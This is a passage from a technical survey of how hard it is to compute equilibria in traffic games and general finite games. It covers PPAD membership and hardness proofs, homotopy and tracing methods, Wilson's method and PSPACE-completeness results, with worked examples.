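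Meunier and Pradeau also found an algorithm that, for a fixed number of vertices and classes, takes polynomial time in the number of edges. Only the class with the largest ρ can use an edge, and only if this ρ isn't negative, so the algorithm can find the possible supports using only which ρ are positive and how they compare.

With two classes on parallel roads, there are only two unknown potentials, one per class, which give the coordinates of a point in a plane. Each road contributes three lines, two where one class's ρ is zero and one where the two classes' ρ are equal. A hundred roads give 300 lines, which divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions. The algorithm computes a candidate support for each region and for the lines and corners between them, then tests each candidate by solving linear equations and inequalities.

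For n vertices and k classes, the space has k(n − 1) dimensions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the dimension. Two classes on the 8 × 8 grid give 126 dimensions, so the method is practical only for very small networks. A polynomial-time algorithm for all networks is unlikely, because Klimm and Warode later proved the problem PPAD-hard.

### Tolls or demands

Every point on the toll path is an equilibrium of a network with an artificial toll. The toll depends on the user's arbitrary choice of trees, so a planner learns nothing useful from these intermediate equilibria. In the example, the toll path starts with all vehicles on the first road, which doesn't happen at any positive demand without a toll. A path that follows demand would show that the lorries prefer the first road in light traffic and switch at two thirds of full demand.

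The two approaches also require different proofs of PPAD membership. Meunier and Pradeau remark that their problem is in PPAD because it is a linear complementarity problem. That isn't sufficient, since some linear complementarity problems have no solution. Proving membership also requires the proof that there is no second ray and a direction for each path. Todd's 1976 work provides the direction.

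When demand is the parameter, λ stays between 0 and 1, so flows can't grow without limit. Instead, the proof has to show that the path can't end at a second equilibrium with λ = 0, which is easy because the empty network has only one equilibrium. It is harder to find the path's direction from the determinant of the block Laplacian and to cross supports where this determinant is zero.

### Membership without following a path

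Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, prove PPAD membership for both kinds of traffic game without constructing an equilibrium path. They build on a 2010 result by Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis, which characterises PPAD as the class of problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a piecewise linear function. The function is given by a circuit that uses only addition, subtraction, maximum, minimum and multiplication by constants.

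For the two roads, such a function is easy to write down. Let p be the share of cars and r the share of lorries on the first road. The function adds to each share the cost of the second road minus that of the first, and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

- new p = min(1, max(0, p + x₂ − x₁));
- new r = min(1, max(0, r + 2x₂ + 1 − 3x₁)).

The loads are x₁ = 2p + r and x₂ = 3 − x₁. A share stays the same only if the two roads are equally good for that class, or if the whole class is already on the better one. The fixed points are therefore exactly the equilibria, and the only one here is p = 3/4 and r = 0. Applying the function repeatedly may not reach it. If everybody starts on the first road, the function moves everybody back and forth between the two roads forever.

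On larger networks, each class has to find a minimum-cost flow, which is an optimisation problem. A best response can jump when costs change slightly, and these circuits can only compute continuous functions. This rules out the obvious approach of computing every class's best response and looking for a fixed point. Vijay Vazirani and Yannakakis met a similar obstacle in their 2011 work on markets and wrote that they did not see how to overcome it.

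Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues solve this with the linear-OPT-gate, a circuit component that minimises a convex function subject to linear constraints. Its output only has to be correct at a fixed point of the whole circuit. The gate has an auxiliary variable for each constraint. At a fixed point, this variable must be 1 if the constraint is violated and 0 if it holds strictly, and can take any value between 0 and 1 if it holds with equality. Each update moves the current solution a small step ε in the direction that lowers the objective, and pushes it back from each constraint according to that constraint's auxiliary variable.

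For example, suppose the gate has to find the smallest number z with z ≥ 1, in the range from −2 to 2. If h is the auxiliary variable, the update is

new z = z − ε + h,

cut off at −2 and 2. If ε is less than 1, z stays the same only when h = ε, which requires z = 1, the correct answer. If ε were 2, even h = 1 couldn't stop z from falling, and the only fixed point would be at −2, which violates the constraint. The main technical result of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues is that one can always compute a small enough ε in advance, without knowing the inputs that the gate will receive.

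The coefficients on the left-hand side of the constraints must be fixed. If they could vary, the gate could divide one variable by another, and a circuit could have √2 as its only fixed point. That is impossible, because a piecewise linear circuit with rational constants always has a rational fixed point.

The restriction is not a problem in traffic games, where these coefficients only describe which edges meet at which vertices. For classes of tiny users, each gate finds a minimum-cost flow at the current loads. For large players, it minimises the player's total cost given everyone else's flow. Once the gate is available, the proof of PPAD membership takes a few lines in both cases.

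The result is also more general because it allows piecewise linear costs. A large player's marginal cost then contains the product of its own flow and a slope that changes with the load. The circuit can't multiply two variables, but it can switch between fixed multiples of the flow. Each player's total cost must still be convex in its own flow, and the network must not let flow circulate at zero cost. A cost function may have exponentially many pieces as long as a small circuit describes them, whereas a linear complementarity problem with a variable for every piece would be too large to write down.

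The same gate applies to two-player matrix games, networks of such games, and several problems about markets, auctions and fair division. It works only for problems with rational solutions. For example, it doesn't apply when a single class with demand 1 has costs x² and 2x² on two parallel roads, because the equilibrium share on the first road is 2 − √2, which is irrational.

This proof is much shorter and easier to adapt than the proofs based on paths, but unlike them, it doesn't show that the number of equilibria is usually odd, or when demand would have to fall. It also isn't meant as a practical algorithm, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on linear complementarity have performed well in practice.

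It also gives an equilibrium for only one set of demands. One could scale the demands by different values of λ and solve each game separately, but if there are several equilibria, the solutions for neighbouring values may not lie on the same path. Even if they do, they do not reveal the breakpoints. In the example, solving for λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.7 would show the lorries on one road and then on the other, but not that they swap with the cars at λ = 2/3.

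## Why these equilibria are hard to compute: a matrix game built as a network

The membership proof does not show how hard it is to find an equilibrium when players have different costs. Klimm and Warode proved that the problem is also PPAD-hard by turning matrix games into traffic networks. An equilibrium of the network gives an approximate equilibrium of the matrix game, so a fast algorithm for network equilibria would also solve these matrix games and every other problem in PPAD.

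### Games with only wins and losses

The reduction starts from a win-lose game, in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Player 1 picks one of n rows, player 2 picks one of n columns, and the cell where they meet specifies a payoff for each player. A pair of mixed strategies is an ε-approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε in expected payoff by switching to another strategy.

Xi Chen, Shang-Hua Teng and Paul Valiant proved that finding an approximate equilibrium of a win-lose game with ε = n^(−β) is PPAD-complete for every constant β > 0. The network imitates the matrix game only approximately, so the reduction wouldn't work if only exact equilibria were hard to find.

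If each strategy has at most two winning cells, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) shows that with at most three winning cells per strategy, finding an ε-equilibrium is already PPAD-hard for an ε that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

### Rows and columns as routes

The network is a grid with one cell for each entry of the matrix. Player 1 must send one unit of flow from left to right, and player 2 must send one unit from top to bottom. The flow that player 1 sends through row r represents the probability of playing that row, and the flow that player 2 sends through column c represents the probability of playing that column.

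A player should prefer rows or columns where they often win. The network achieves this by charging for congestion only where the player would lose. Each cell contains T main edges for player 1 and T for player 2, and connecting edges join them to each other and to the neighbouring cells. If x is the total flow on an edge, the costs are:

| Edge | Cost for player 1 | Cost for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
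| Player 1's main edges | (1 − u)·x | 0 |
| Player 2's main edges | 0 | (1 − v)·x |
| Player 1's connecting edges | 0 | 4n |
| Player 2's connecting edges | 4n | 0 |

Player 1's main edges are parallel for player 1, who crosses only one of them on any route through the cell. Player 2 must cross all T of them, one after another. The roles are reversed for player 2's main edges.

So if player 2 sends a lot of flow through column c, every main edge of player 1 in that column becomes busy. This adds nothing to player 1's cost in cells with u = 1, but it gives rows with u = 0 in that column a high cost.

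### Why each cell needs many parallel edges

Player 1 also causes congestion for itself, which has no counterpart in a matrix game. Even the best row might become unattractive because player 1 already sends most of its flow there. The T parallel edges reduce this effect because player 1 can spread its flow over all of them, while player 2's flow crosses each one in full.

Suppose player 1 sends y_r through row r and player 2 sends z_c through column c. In a cell with u = 0, all of player 1's main edges carry the same flow z_c from player 2, so player 1 splits its own flow evenly among them. Each edge then carries z_c + y_r/T in total, and player 1's marginal cost there is z_c + 2y_r/T. In a cell with u = 1, the marginal cost is zero.

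Let p_r be the expected payoff of row r in the matrix game, and let k_r be the number of cells in that row with u = 0. Adding up the cells gives

marginal cost of row r = 1 − p_r + 2k_r·y_r/T.

Without the last term, the rows with the lowest marginal cost would be exactly the best responses. The last term is at most 2n/T, because k_r is at most n and y_r is at most 1. At an equilibrium, every row in use has a marginal cost no higher than that of the row with the best payoff, so the payoff of each row in use is at most 2n/T below the best. The same holds for player 2's columns.

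The flows therefore form an approximate equilibrium of the matrix game with an error of at most 2n/T. To get the error down to n^(−β), Klimm and Warode set

T = 2n^(β+1), rounded up if necessary.

### A game with two rows and two columns

For n = 2 and β = 1, this gives T = 8 and an error of at most 2·2/8 = 1/2. Take the following game, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
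| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 can win only in the top left cell and player 2 only in the bottom right. The network has 64 main edges, 16 in each cell. In row 1, player 1 has a congestion cost only in the second cell, so its marginal cost is z₂ + y₁/4. In row 2, it has a congestion cost in both cells, so its marginal cost is z₁ + z₂ + 2·y₂/4 = 1 + y₂/2. Player 2's marginal costs are 1 + z₁/2 for column 1 and y₁ + z₂/4 for column 2.

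These formulas lead to three equilibria:

| Flow through rows 1 and 2 | Flow through columns 1 and 2 | Player 1's marginal costs, rows 1 and 2 | What player 1 could gain in the matrix game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 11/12 and 1 | 0 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 0 and 1 | 7/6 and 7/6 | 0 |
| 6/7 and 1/7 | 1/7 and 6/7 | 15/14 and 15/14 | 1/49 |

The equilibria in the first two rows of the table are also exact equilibria of the matrix game, but the one in the last row is not. There, row 1 of the matrix has an expected payoff of 1/7 and row 2 has 0, but player 1 still sends 1/7 of its flow through row 2 because its own flow congests row 1. Player 1's expected payoff is 6/49, which is 1/49 less than it would get by always playing row 1. Player 2 also loses 1/49, so the error is far below the guaranteed bound of 1/2.

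More edges bring this equilibrium closer to an exact one. With T = 80, the two flows of 1/7 shrink to 1/43.

A game this small can be solved without a network, and an error of 1/2 would be easy to achieve in any case. The hardness comes from large games, where the permitted error is much smaller. The network has 2n²T main edges, or about 4n^(β+3). For n = 100 and β = 1, the error is 1/100 and there are 400 million main edges. This number grows only polynomially with n, which is enough for a reduction.

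### Keeping the players on their own edges

The argument so far assumes that player 1 stays in its row. Without the charge of 4n, player 1 could use player 2's connecting edges to change rows halfway and avoid every expensive cell.

A route along a single row crosses n of player 1's main edges. Each edge has slope at most 1 and carries at most 2 units of flow, of which at most 1 is player 1's. Its marginal cost is therefore at most 3, so the route's marginal cost is at most 3n. A single connecting edge of the other player costs 4n, so neither player uses the other's connecting edges at an equilibrium.

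Another gap is that many of these edges have slope zero for one or both players, but the membership proof requires every slope to be positive. Klimm and Warode replace the zeros with a tiny slope δ and say that the construction still works, but they don't give details.

This gap is easy to fill. A slope of δ adds at most 3δ to a player's marginal cost on an edge, and a route has only polynomially many edges, so the total effect on the comparison between rows is at most δ times a polynomial in the size of the network. Doubling T halves the original error, and a small enough δ keeps the added error below the other half. Such a δ needs only a few digits, so the network is still quick to write down.

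### Two players, or two classes of tiny users

Together with the membership proof, the reduction shows that finding an equilibrium of an atomic splittable game with player-specific costs aᵢ·x + bᵢ is PPAD-complete. The problem remains PPAD-complete even when there are only two players, each with a demand of one unit, and the network is planar (it can be drawn without crossing edges).

Allowing approximate network equilibria doesn't make the problem much easier either. If the marginal cost of every route in use is within η of the lowest, the same comparison of rows gives an error of at most 2n/T + η in the matrix game. The problem is therefore still PPAD-hard if η shrinks polynomially with n.

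The construction also works if a class of tiny users replaces each player. A tiny user doesn't take into account how they slow down the rest of their class, so the cost of a row is

1 − p_r + k_r·y_r/T,

without the factor 2. The error is at most n/T, and T = n^(β+1) edges are enough. In the example, four edges per class and cell lead to exactly the same three equilibria as eight edges do for two large players.

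Meunier and Pradeau proved that the problem with several classes is in PPAD and asked whether it is also PPAD-complete. The reduction shows that it is, even with two classes. Their polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed number of vertices doesn't apply here, because the grid grows with n.

### How the easy cases escape

The hard networks combine a complicated layout with players who care about congestion in different places. Removing either feature makes the problem easy. On parallel edges, Harks and Timmermans's algorithm runs in polynomial time, however much the players' slopes differ. If all players have the same slopes, a convex quadratic program finds the equilibrium on any network, even if their constants b differ.

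The slopes also have to differ by a lot. Suppose two players with slopes a₁ and a₂ change their flows on an edge by w₁ and w₂. Multiplying each change in flow by the resulting change in that player's marginal cost and adding the products gives

2a₁w₁² + (a₁ + a₂)·w₁w₂ + 2a₂w₂².

This is positive whenever the changes are not both zero and the larger slope is less than 7 + 4√3 (about 13.9) times the smaller. If the slopes satisfy this bound on every edge, the two-player game has a unique equilibrium, and interior-point methods for monotone linear complementarity problems find it in polynomial time. In the grid, the ratio on many edges is 1/δ, which is far above the bound. The reduction therefore gives little evidence about how hard it is to find an equilibrium between two delivery companies whose costs of delay differ by a factor of two or three.

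Equilibria are hard to compute for a different reason when players can't split their traffic. In these unsplittable congestion games, each player sends one unit along a single route. If all players face the same costs, the game has a function that falls whenever a player switches to a route with a lower cost. For example, an edge with cost x and three users contributes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to this function. If one user leaves, the contribution falls by 3, which was that user's cost on the edge.

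Players who keep switching to better routes must therefore reach an equilibrium eventually, although it may take exponentially many moves. The complexity class PLS, for "polynomial local search", contains the problems of finding a solution that no small change can improve. Alex Fabrikant and colleagues, and later Heiner Ackermann and colleagues, proved that finding an equilibrium of an unsplittable game is PLS-complete. Klimm and Warode point out that these proofs need networks that are far from planar and a growing number of players.

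When players can split their traffic and have the same linear costs, an equilibrium can be found by minimising a convex function, which is easy because any local minimum is also the global one. With player-specific slopes, there is generally no such function. The demand multiplier λ doesn't measure progress along the equilibrium path either, because it can fall.

### Why researchers believe that PPAD is hard

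PPAD-hardness is evidence that a problem has no fast algorithm only to the extent that some problem in PPAD is difficult. Goldberg acknowledged in 2011 that one weakness of this evidence was that researchers knew only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones.

Since then, cryptography has provided much better evidence. The approach hides a long computation in a chain, such as repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large number with unknown factors. Nobody knows how to get the final result much faster than by doing all the squarings in order. Each state of the chain contains an intermediate result and a short proof that it is correct, and the successor procedure carries out the next step. A further construction makes the steps reversible, which gives a predecessor procedure. Any fast way to find the end of the chain would yield either a shortcut through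 the computation or a false proof.

*No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions from which researchers have derived hardness in this way. In 2015, Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen used program obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its workings. Later proofs used the difficulty of solving linear equations with small random errors. A 2026 proof by Choudhuri uses the Short Integer Solution problem, where the task is to combine given vectors, using small coefficients, so that they add up to zero modulo some number.

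If any one of these sets of assumptions is true, PPAD contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. These results also give problems that are hard on average, not just in a few contrived cases. But they don't show that typical traffic games are hard, because translating such a chain into a network would produce a very unusual one.

The hidden chains also have a measure of progress, the number of steps completed, so the resulting problems lie in PLS as well as PPAD. This suggests that PPAD-complete problems would be hard even if the chains they encode were much better behaved than an arbitrary equilibrium path.

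### The state of the question in December 2026

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems or proved that none exists. Proving that none exists would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow still described P versus NP as open in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a Computational Complexity blog post dated 3 December 2026, and doubted that anyone would settle it soon. A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would be less dramatic than a proof that P = NP, since it wouldn't imply that P = NP.

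Recent work on equilibria still leaves open whether PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. For example, *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) determines which kinds of demand curves make it hard to find an equilibrium between firms that compete in several markets. Its boundary between easy and hard cases is exact "unless PPAD search admits polynomial-time algorithms".

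A related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, was refuted this year. It says that solving the satisfiability problem 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, reports that OpenAI announced a proof in October that the hypothesis is false. The new algorithm reduces the exponent from a multiple of n to a multiple of n·log log n/√(log n).

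The new algorithm also applies to PPAD problems. It can search for an end of a chain if we write the condition that a state is an end as a 3-SAT formula, which needs about as many variables as the successor and predecessor circuits have gates. But the algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a logarithmic factor, so the running time is still very far from polynomial.

Researchers who study PPAD also use their own exponential-time hypothesis. The version in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) is that finding an end takes about 2^M steps for circuits described in M bits, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this hypothesis because it ignores those factors.

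This hypothesis matters for approximate equilibria with a constant error, which the n^(−β) result doesn't cover. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites a 2016 theorem by Aviad Rubinstein that, if the hypothesis is true, finding an approximate equilibrium with some constant error takes roughly m^(log m) steps in matrix games with m rows and columns, which is more than polynomial. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors and are still improving. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, reduce the error for two-player games to about 0.3095, below the 1/3 that had long seemed hard to beat.

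Hardness results for approximation have also improved. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) proved that it is hard to find market equilibria in which every buyer gets an almost optimal bundle of goods. Their proof depended on a conjecture, the PCP theorem for PPAD, which is roughly that finding a solution remains hard even if the solution may violate a small constant fraction of the conditions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a set of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, now includes a theorem of this kind.

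The same collection includes algorithms for mean-payoff games that take slightly more than polynomial time. In these games, two players move a token around a graph, and one pays the other the average of the weights along the way. Mean-payoff games can be reduced to a fixed-point problem in PPAD, but nobody has shown them to be PPAD-complete, so these algorithms don't carry over to the traffic games.

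## General finite games: tracing beliefs and payoffs instead of demands

Most games have no demand to increase from zero, so a path-following method for general finite games has to vary something else, such as the players' beliefs, how carefully they choose, or their payoffs. The intermediate games are then no longer the same problem with lower demand. There are also many possible starting games, and the choice among them can determine which equilibrium the method finds if the final game has several.

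### Tracing beliefs

John Harsanyi used this idea in 1975 to explain which equilibrium rational players would choose. He and Reinhard Selten developed his tracing procedure further in a 1988 book. The players begin with prior beliefs about what the others will do. In the starting game G₀, payoffs depend only on a player's own action and these beliefs, so each player chooses the best response to the prior. The procedure then follows the equilibrium through the games

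G_t = (1 − t)·G₀ + t·G

as t goes from 0 to 1, where G is the real game. The players give less and less weight to their prior beliefs and more to what the others actually do. Goldberg and colleagues note that Harsanyi seems to have found this procedure independently of the homotopy method.

The stag hunt, which Goldberg uses to illustrate multiple equilibria, is a simple example. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. They catch the stag only if both hunt it, and each then gets a payoff of 8. A hunter can catch a hare alone, for a payoff of 1. The game has three equilibria: both hunt the stag, both hunt hares, or each hunts the stag with probability 1/8.

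Let p be a hunter's prior probability that the other hunts the stag, and let q be the actual probability. In G_t, the hunter expects

(1 − t)·8p + t·8q

from hunting the stag and 1 from hunting a hare. Suppose the first hunter's prior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/16. At t = 0, the first hunts the stag and the second hunts hares. As t grows, the second hunter takes more account of the first hunter's actual choice, and at t = 1/15 the stag becomes equally attractive. The second hunter switches while t stays at 1/15, and both hunt the stag from then on.

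With priors of 0.13 and 0.01, the hunters again start with different choices, but now the first hunter switches to hares at t ≈ 0.04, when hunting the stag alone becomes worse than hunting a hare. The second hunter would not have switched to the stag until t ≈ 0.12. Both then hunt hares, although they would be better off hunting the stag together.

For given priors, the tracing procedure leads to a single equilibrium in almost all games. In *A Differentiable Homotopy to Compute Nash Equilibria of n-Person Games* (2001), Herings and Peeters construct a smooth path to this equilibrium for any number of players.

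### Players who make fewer and fewer mistakes

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium offers another starting point. It assumes that players choose better actions more often, but not always. In the logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(γ × its expected payoff),

where γ measures how precisely the players choose. At γ = 0, they choose every action with equal probability. As γ goes to infinity, their mistakes disappear and the limit is a Nash equilibrium. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) mentions homotopy methods that compute Nash equilibria as such limits.

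In the stag hunt, both hunters have the same probability p of hunting the stag in every logit equilibrium, and it satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γ·(8p − 1).

The path starts at p = 1/2, where hunting the stag gives an expected payoff of 4. It reaches p = 0.8 at γ ≈ 0.26 and p = 0.99 at γ ≈ 0.66, and leads to the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag. If each hunter's share of the stag were worth less than 2, the path would instead lead to the equilibrium in which both hunt hares.

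The other two Nash equilibria lie on a separate curve, which exists only for γ above about 4.57 and has a turning point there at p ≈ 0.028. From the turning point, one branch leads to p = 0 and the other to p = 1/8. This is the same pairing of equilibria as in matrix games and flow games.

The branch to p = 1/8 also shows that players need not choose with equal probability between actions that are equally good in the limit. *EvoQRE* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, describes the limit as a uniform choice among the best actions, which is not true in general. The payoff difference shrinks as γ grows, so their product can approach a non-zero number. On this branch the product approaches ln(1/7), about −1.95, which gives probabilities of 1/8 and 7/8.

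Researchers have adapted the logit path to find equilibria with additional properties. In games with several moves, some Nash equilibria rely on threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. A sequential equilibrium rules these out by requiring sensible choices even at points that the players never reach. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) explains that a version of the logit path leads to such an equilibrium, but develops a different path because some of the logit path's variables can go to minus infinity, which is inconvenient for computation. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) modifies the logit path so that its limits are perfect equilibria, which are still reasonable if players occasionally make small mistakes.

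### Following a curve numerically

With three or more players, even the equations for a fixed support are nonlinear. Suppose it takes three hunters to catch the stag. If each of the others hunts it with probability q, a hunter's expected payoff from joining them is 8q². The symmetric mixed equilibrium has q² = 1/8, so q is the irrational number 1/√8 ≈ 0.354. The path between two supports is generally a curve, as it is in a traffic network with curved edge costs.

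Programs usually follow a smooth curve by taking predictor and corrector steps. The predictor moves a short distance along the tangent, which leads slightly away from the curve. The corrector then uses Newton's method to return to it.

We can try this on the logit path of the two-player stag hunt, where the condition is H = ln(p/(1 − p)) − γ·(8p − 1) = 0. At the start, γ = 0 and p = 0.5, and the tangent in (γ, p) coordinates is (0.8, 0.6). A step of length 0.1 along the tangent leads to γ = 0.08 and p = 0.56, where H is −0.037. One Newton step at right angles to the tangent leads to γ ≈ 0.0754 and p ≈ 0.5662, where H is about 0.0003. The program computes a new tangent there and repeats.

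The corrector changes γ as well as p, so the program can follow the curve around a turning point, where keeping γ fixed could leave no nearby solution. To avoid reversing along the curve, the program chooses the tangent direction that makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the previous one.

A program that takes too long a step can still jump to another branch without detecting it. The safe step length depends on how sharply the curve bends and how close other parts of it are, and both are usually unknown in advance.

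### Wilson's method: one more player at a time

Robert Wilson proposed a method in 1971 that keeps the supports of the Lemke–Howson algorithm. Fargier and colleagues published the first implementation in 2022.

The method first fixes one action for every player. At level 1, only the first player may choose freely, so finding the best action is easy. At level 2, the first two players may choose freely while the others keep their fixed actions, and so on until every player is free to choose.

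To move up a level, the method in effect adds a large bonus to the new player's payoff for the fixed action, then follows the equilibrium as the bonus changes. With two players, a large bonus leaves only one equilibrium. With three, it fixes the third player's action but leaves a game between the other two that may have several equilibria, so the method has to solve that smaller game first.

The path can also return to a lower level. Suppose the two-player game has equilibria A, B and C, and the method starts level 3 from A. The bonus may fall at first but later grow without limit again, with the first two players now at B. The method then returns to level 2 and follows the path from B, which may lead to C, and from C it goes up to level 3 again. If there are no ties, every point on the path has a unique continuation, so the method must eventually reach an equilibrium of the full game.

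Each piece of the path is a curve defined by polynomial equations. Fargier and colleagues look for the other end of this curve directly, without tracing it in small steps. They try adding one equation at a time, which either sets some action's probability to zero or makes some action a best response. For each candidate equation, they solve the resulting system exactly with Gröbner bases, a method from computer algebra, and check whether the solution satisfies all the inequalities. In a game with five players and three actions each, finding the end of one piece may require solving up to 15 such systems.

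If a tie allows several continuations, the program searches them one after another and backtracks from dead ends. If the equations have a continuum of solutions, it changes the payoffs slightly and finds only an approximate equilibrium.

Fargier and colleagues compared the method with support enumeration, which tries supports in order of size. They generated 100 games for each configuration, with three to seven players and two to four actions per player. They then removed the games in which they found an equilibrium without randomisation, which left 10 to 40 games per configuration. Each method had five minutes per game.

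Support enumeration was faster than Wilson's method in games with up to six players and two actions each. The two methods were about equally fast with seven players, and Wilson's method was faster when players had at least three actions. A game with five players and three actions each has 7⁵ = 16,807 possible combinations of supports, so testing them one by one is slow unless an equilibrium has small supports.

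### Game trees and paths through the interior

In an extensive-form game, such as poker, players move in turn and may not know everything that has happened so far. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. A pure strategy specifies an action at each of the player's information sets, so the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

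Bernhard von Stengel's sequence form avoids this problem. It assigns each sequence of a player's own actions a value, the product of those actions' probabilities. At each information set, the values of the continuations must add up to the value of the sequence that leads there, like one unit of flow moving through a tree of the player's own decisions.

Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, uses this form to construct smooth paths for any number of players. In the simpler version, each player maximises

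(1 − t) × expected payoff + t × sum of (x⁰·ln x − x),

where the sum runs over the player's complete sequences, x is the value of a sequence, and x⁰ is its value at the starting point. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero, so no sequence's value can reach zero while t is positive.

At t = 1, payoffs don't matter and the only solution is x = x⁰, so the user can start from any strategies that use every action. The method then follows the path to t = 0, where the logarithm disappears and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

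For example, suppose a player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0, starting with equal probabilities. The probability of the better action rises from 0.5 at t = 1 to about 0.71 at t = 0.5, 0.95 at t = 0.1 and 0.995 at t = 0.01. The support changes only in the limit, so there are no pivots along the way.

Hou proves that the path exists using Browder's theorem. The method adds a tiny term to the payoffs to rule out branches, and almost every choice of this term makes the path a smooth curve. A second version uses the logarithms of the probabilities of individual actions instead of those of complete sequences.

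Hou tested both versions on 20 random games of each size, with payoffs between −10 and 10 and random starting points. A run counted as successful if t fell below 0.0001 before the program reached its limits on steps and time. The following table shows some of the results, with a slash separating the two versions' values. Hou doesn't give the unit of time, which is presumably seconds.

| Players | Tree depth | Actions | Unknowns | Median steps | Median time | Failed runs |
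|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 49 | 157 / 157 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 0% / 0% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 193 | 240 / 197 | 157 / 122 | 0% / 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 385 | 279 / 227 | 1,048 / 989 | 25% / 15% |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 193 | 234 / 239 | 709 / 749 | 10% / 20% |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 241 | 113 / 119 | 151 / 159 | 0% / 0% |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 221 | 137 / 142 | 308 / 322 | 0% / 0% |

In the three-player games with depth 8, one player has 73 information sets with two actions each. This gives the player 2⁷³ (about 10²²) pure strategies but only 146 non-empty sequences, so the sequence form is much smaller than the normal form.

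The number of steps hardly grows with the size of the game. Between depths 5 and 8, it less than doubles while the total time grows about 200-fold, so most of the extra time comes from the work within each step. The number of possible outcomes also affects the time. Two of the game sizes have 193 unknowns, but the one with five actions takes around five times as long as the other, probably because its trees have 625 outcomes instead of 128.

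These are random games, so the results don't show how long the path can be in the worst case.

### Why the selected equilibrium is harder to find

Finding any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the equilibrium that the tracing procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. It is also PSPACE-complete to find the fixed point that the general homotopy method finds, or the equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds, whichever label is missing at the start.

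Their proof starts from the problem of finding the far end of the particular chain that begins at the start state, which Papadimitriou had shown to be PSPACE-complete. It then builds a function whose fixed points follow this chain:

1. Divide a cube into 2ⁿ small cubes along each side, and turn each chain into a long thin tube of small cubes. Colours 1, 2 and 3 run along the tube, and colour 0 fills the space around it.
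2. Define a function that moves every point slightly, in a direction given by the colour. Colours 1, 2 and 3 increase one coordinate each, while colour 0 decreases all three. These movements can cancel out only where all four colours meet, which happens only at the ends of tubes.
3. Choose a starting function with a single fixed point, at the place where the tube for the start state enters the cube. In the space around the tubes, the starting function and the final one both decrease all three coordinates, so no mixture of them has a fixed point there.

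The path of fixed points is connected, so it can't jump from one tube to another. It must end at the far end of the tube where it started, which identifies the far end of the chain.

Goldberg and colleagues build a game in which many small players use their probabilities to compute the function, and another player acts as a switch between the starting function and the final one. They then combine all the small players into two large ones. At first, both large players receive a payoff of 1 for their first strategy and nothing for any other. As they abandon this strategy, a small bonus that kept the switch in its starting position disappears, and the switch moves to the other.

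The Lemke–Howson algorithm needs an extra step because the user can choose any label. Goldberg and colleagues put two copies of the game into a larger one so that, for any label, at least one copy doesn't contain the strategy that receives the artificial bonus. That copy shows the end of the chain.

The gap between PPAD and PSPACE comes from the difference between checking that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, which is easy, and checking that it is the selected equilibrium. The obvious proof that it is the selected one is the path that leads to it, which may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a short proof that works in general, and if PSPACE is larger than NP, as most researchers believe, a short proof can't always exist.

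Cutting two chains and reconnecting each beginning to the other chain's end also shows the gap. The set of ends stays the same, so a PPAD problem is unaffected, but each beginning now leads to a different end. Chen and Deng's proof that a two-dimensional fixed-point problem is PPAD-complete reconnects chains like this wherever they cross. Goldberg and colleagues therefore worked in three dimensions, where chains can pass each other without crossing. Goldberg later proved PSPACE-completeness in two dimensions as well, in *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* (2015).

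The tubes also explain how the parameter can reverse exponentially many times. Goldberg and colleagues choose two thin layers that the tube crosses repeatedly. In one layer, they make the final function's movements ten times as large, so a fixed point there requires t to be at most 1/4. In the other, they make the movements a tenth as large, so t must be at least 3/4. Every time the path goes from one layer to the other, t must change by at least 1/2.

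### Is the same true of demand tracing?

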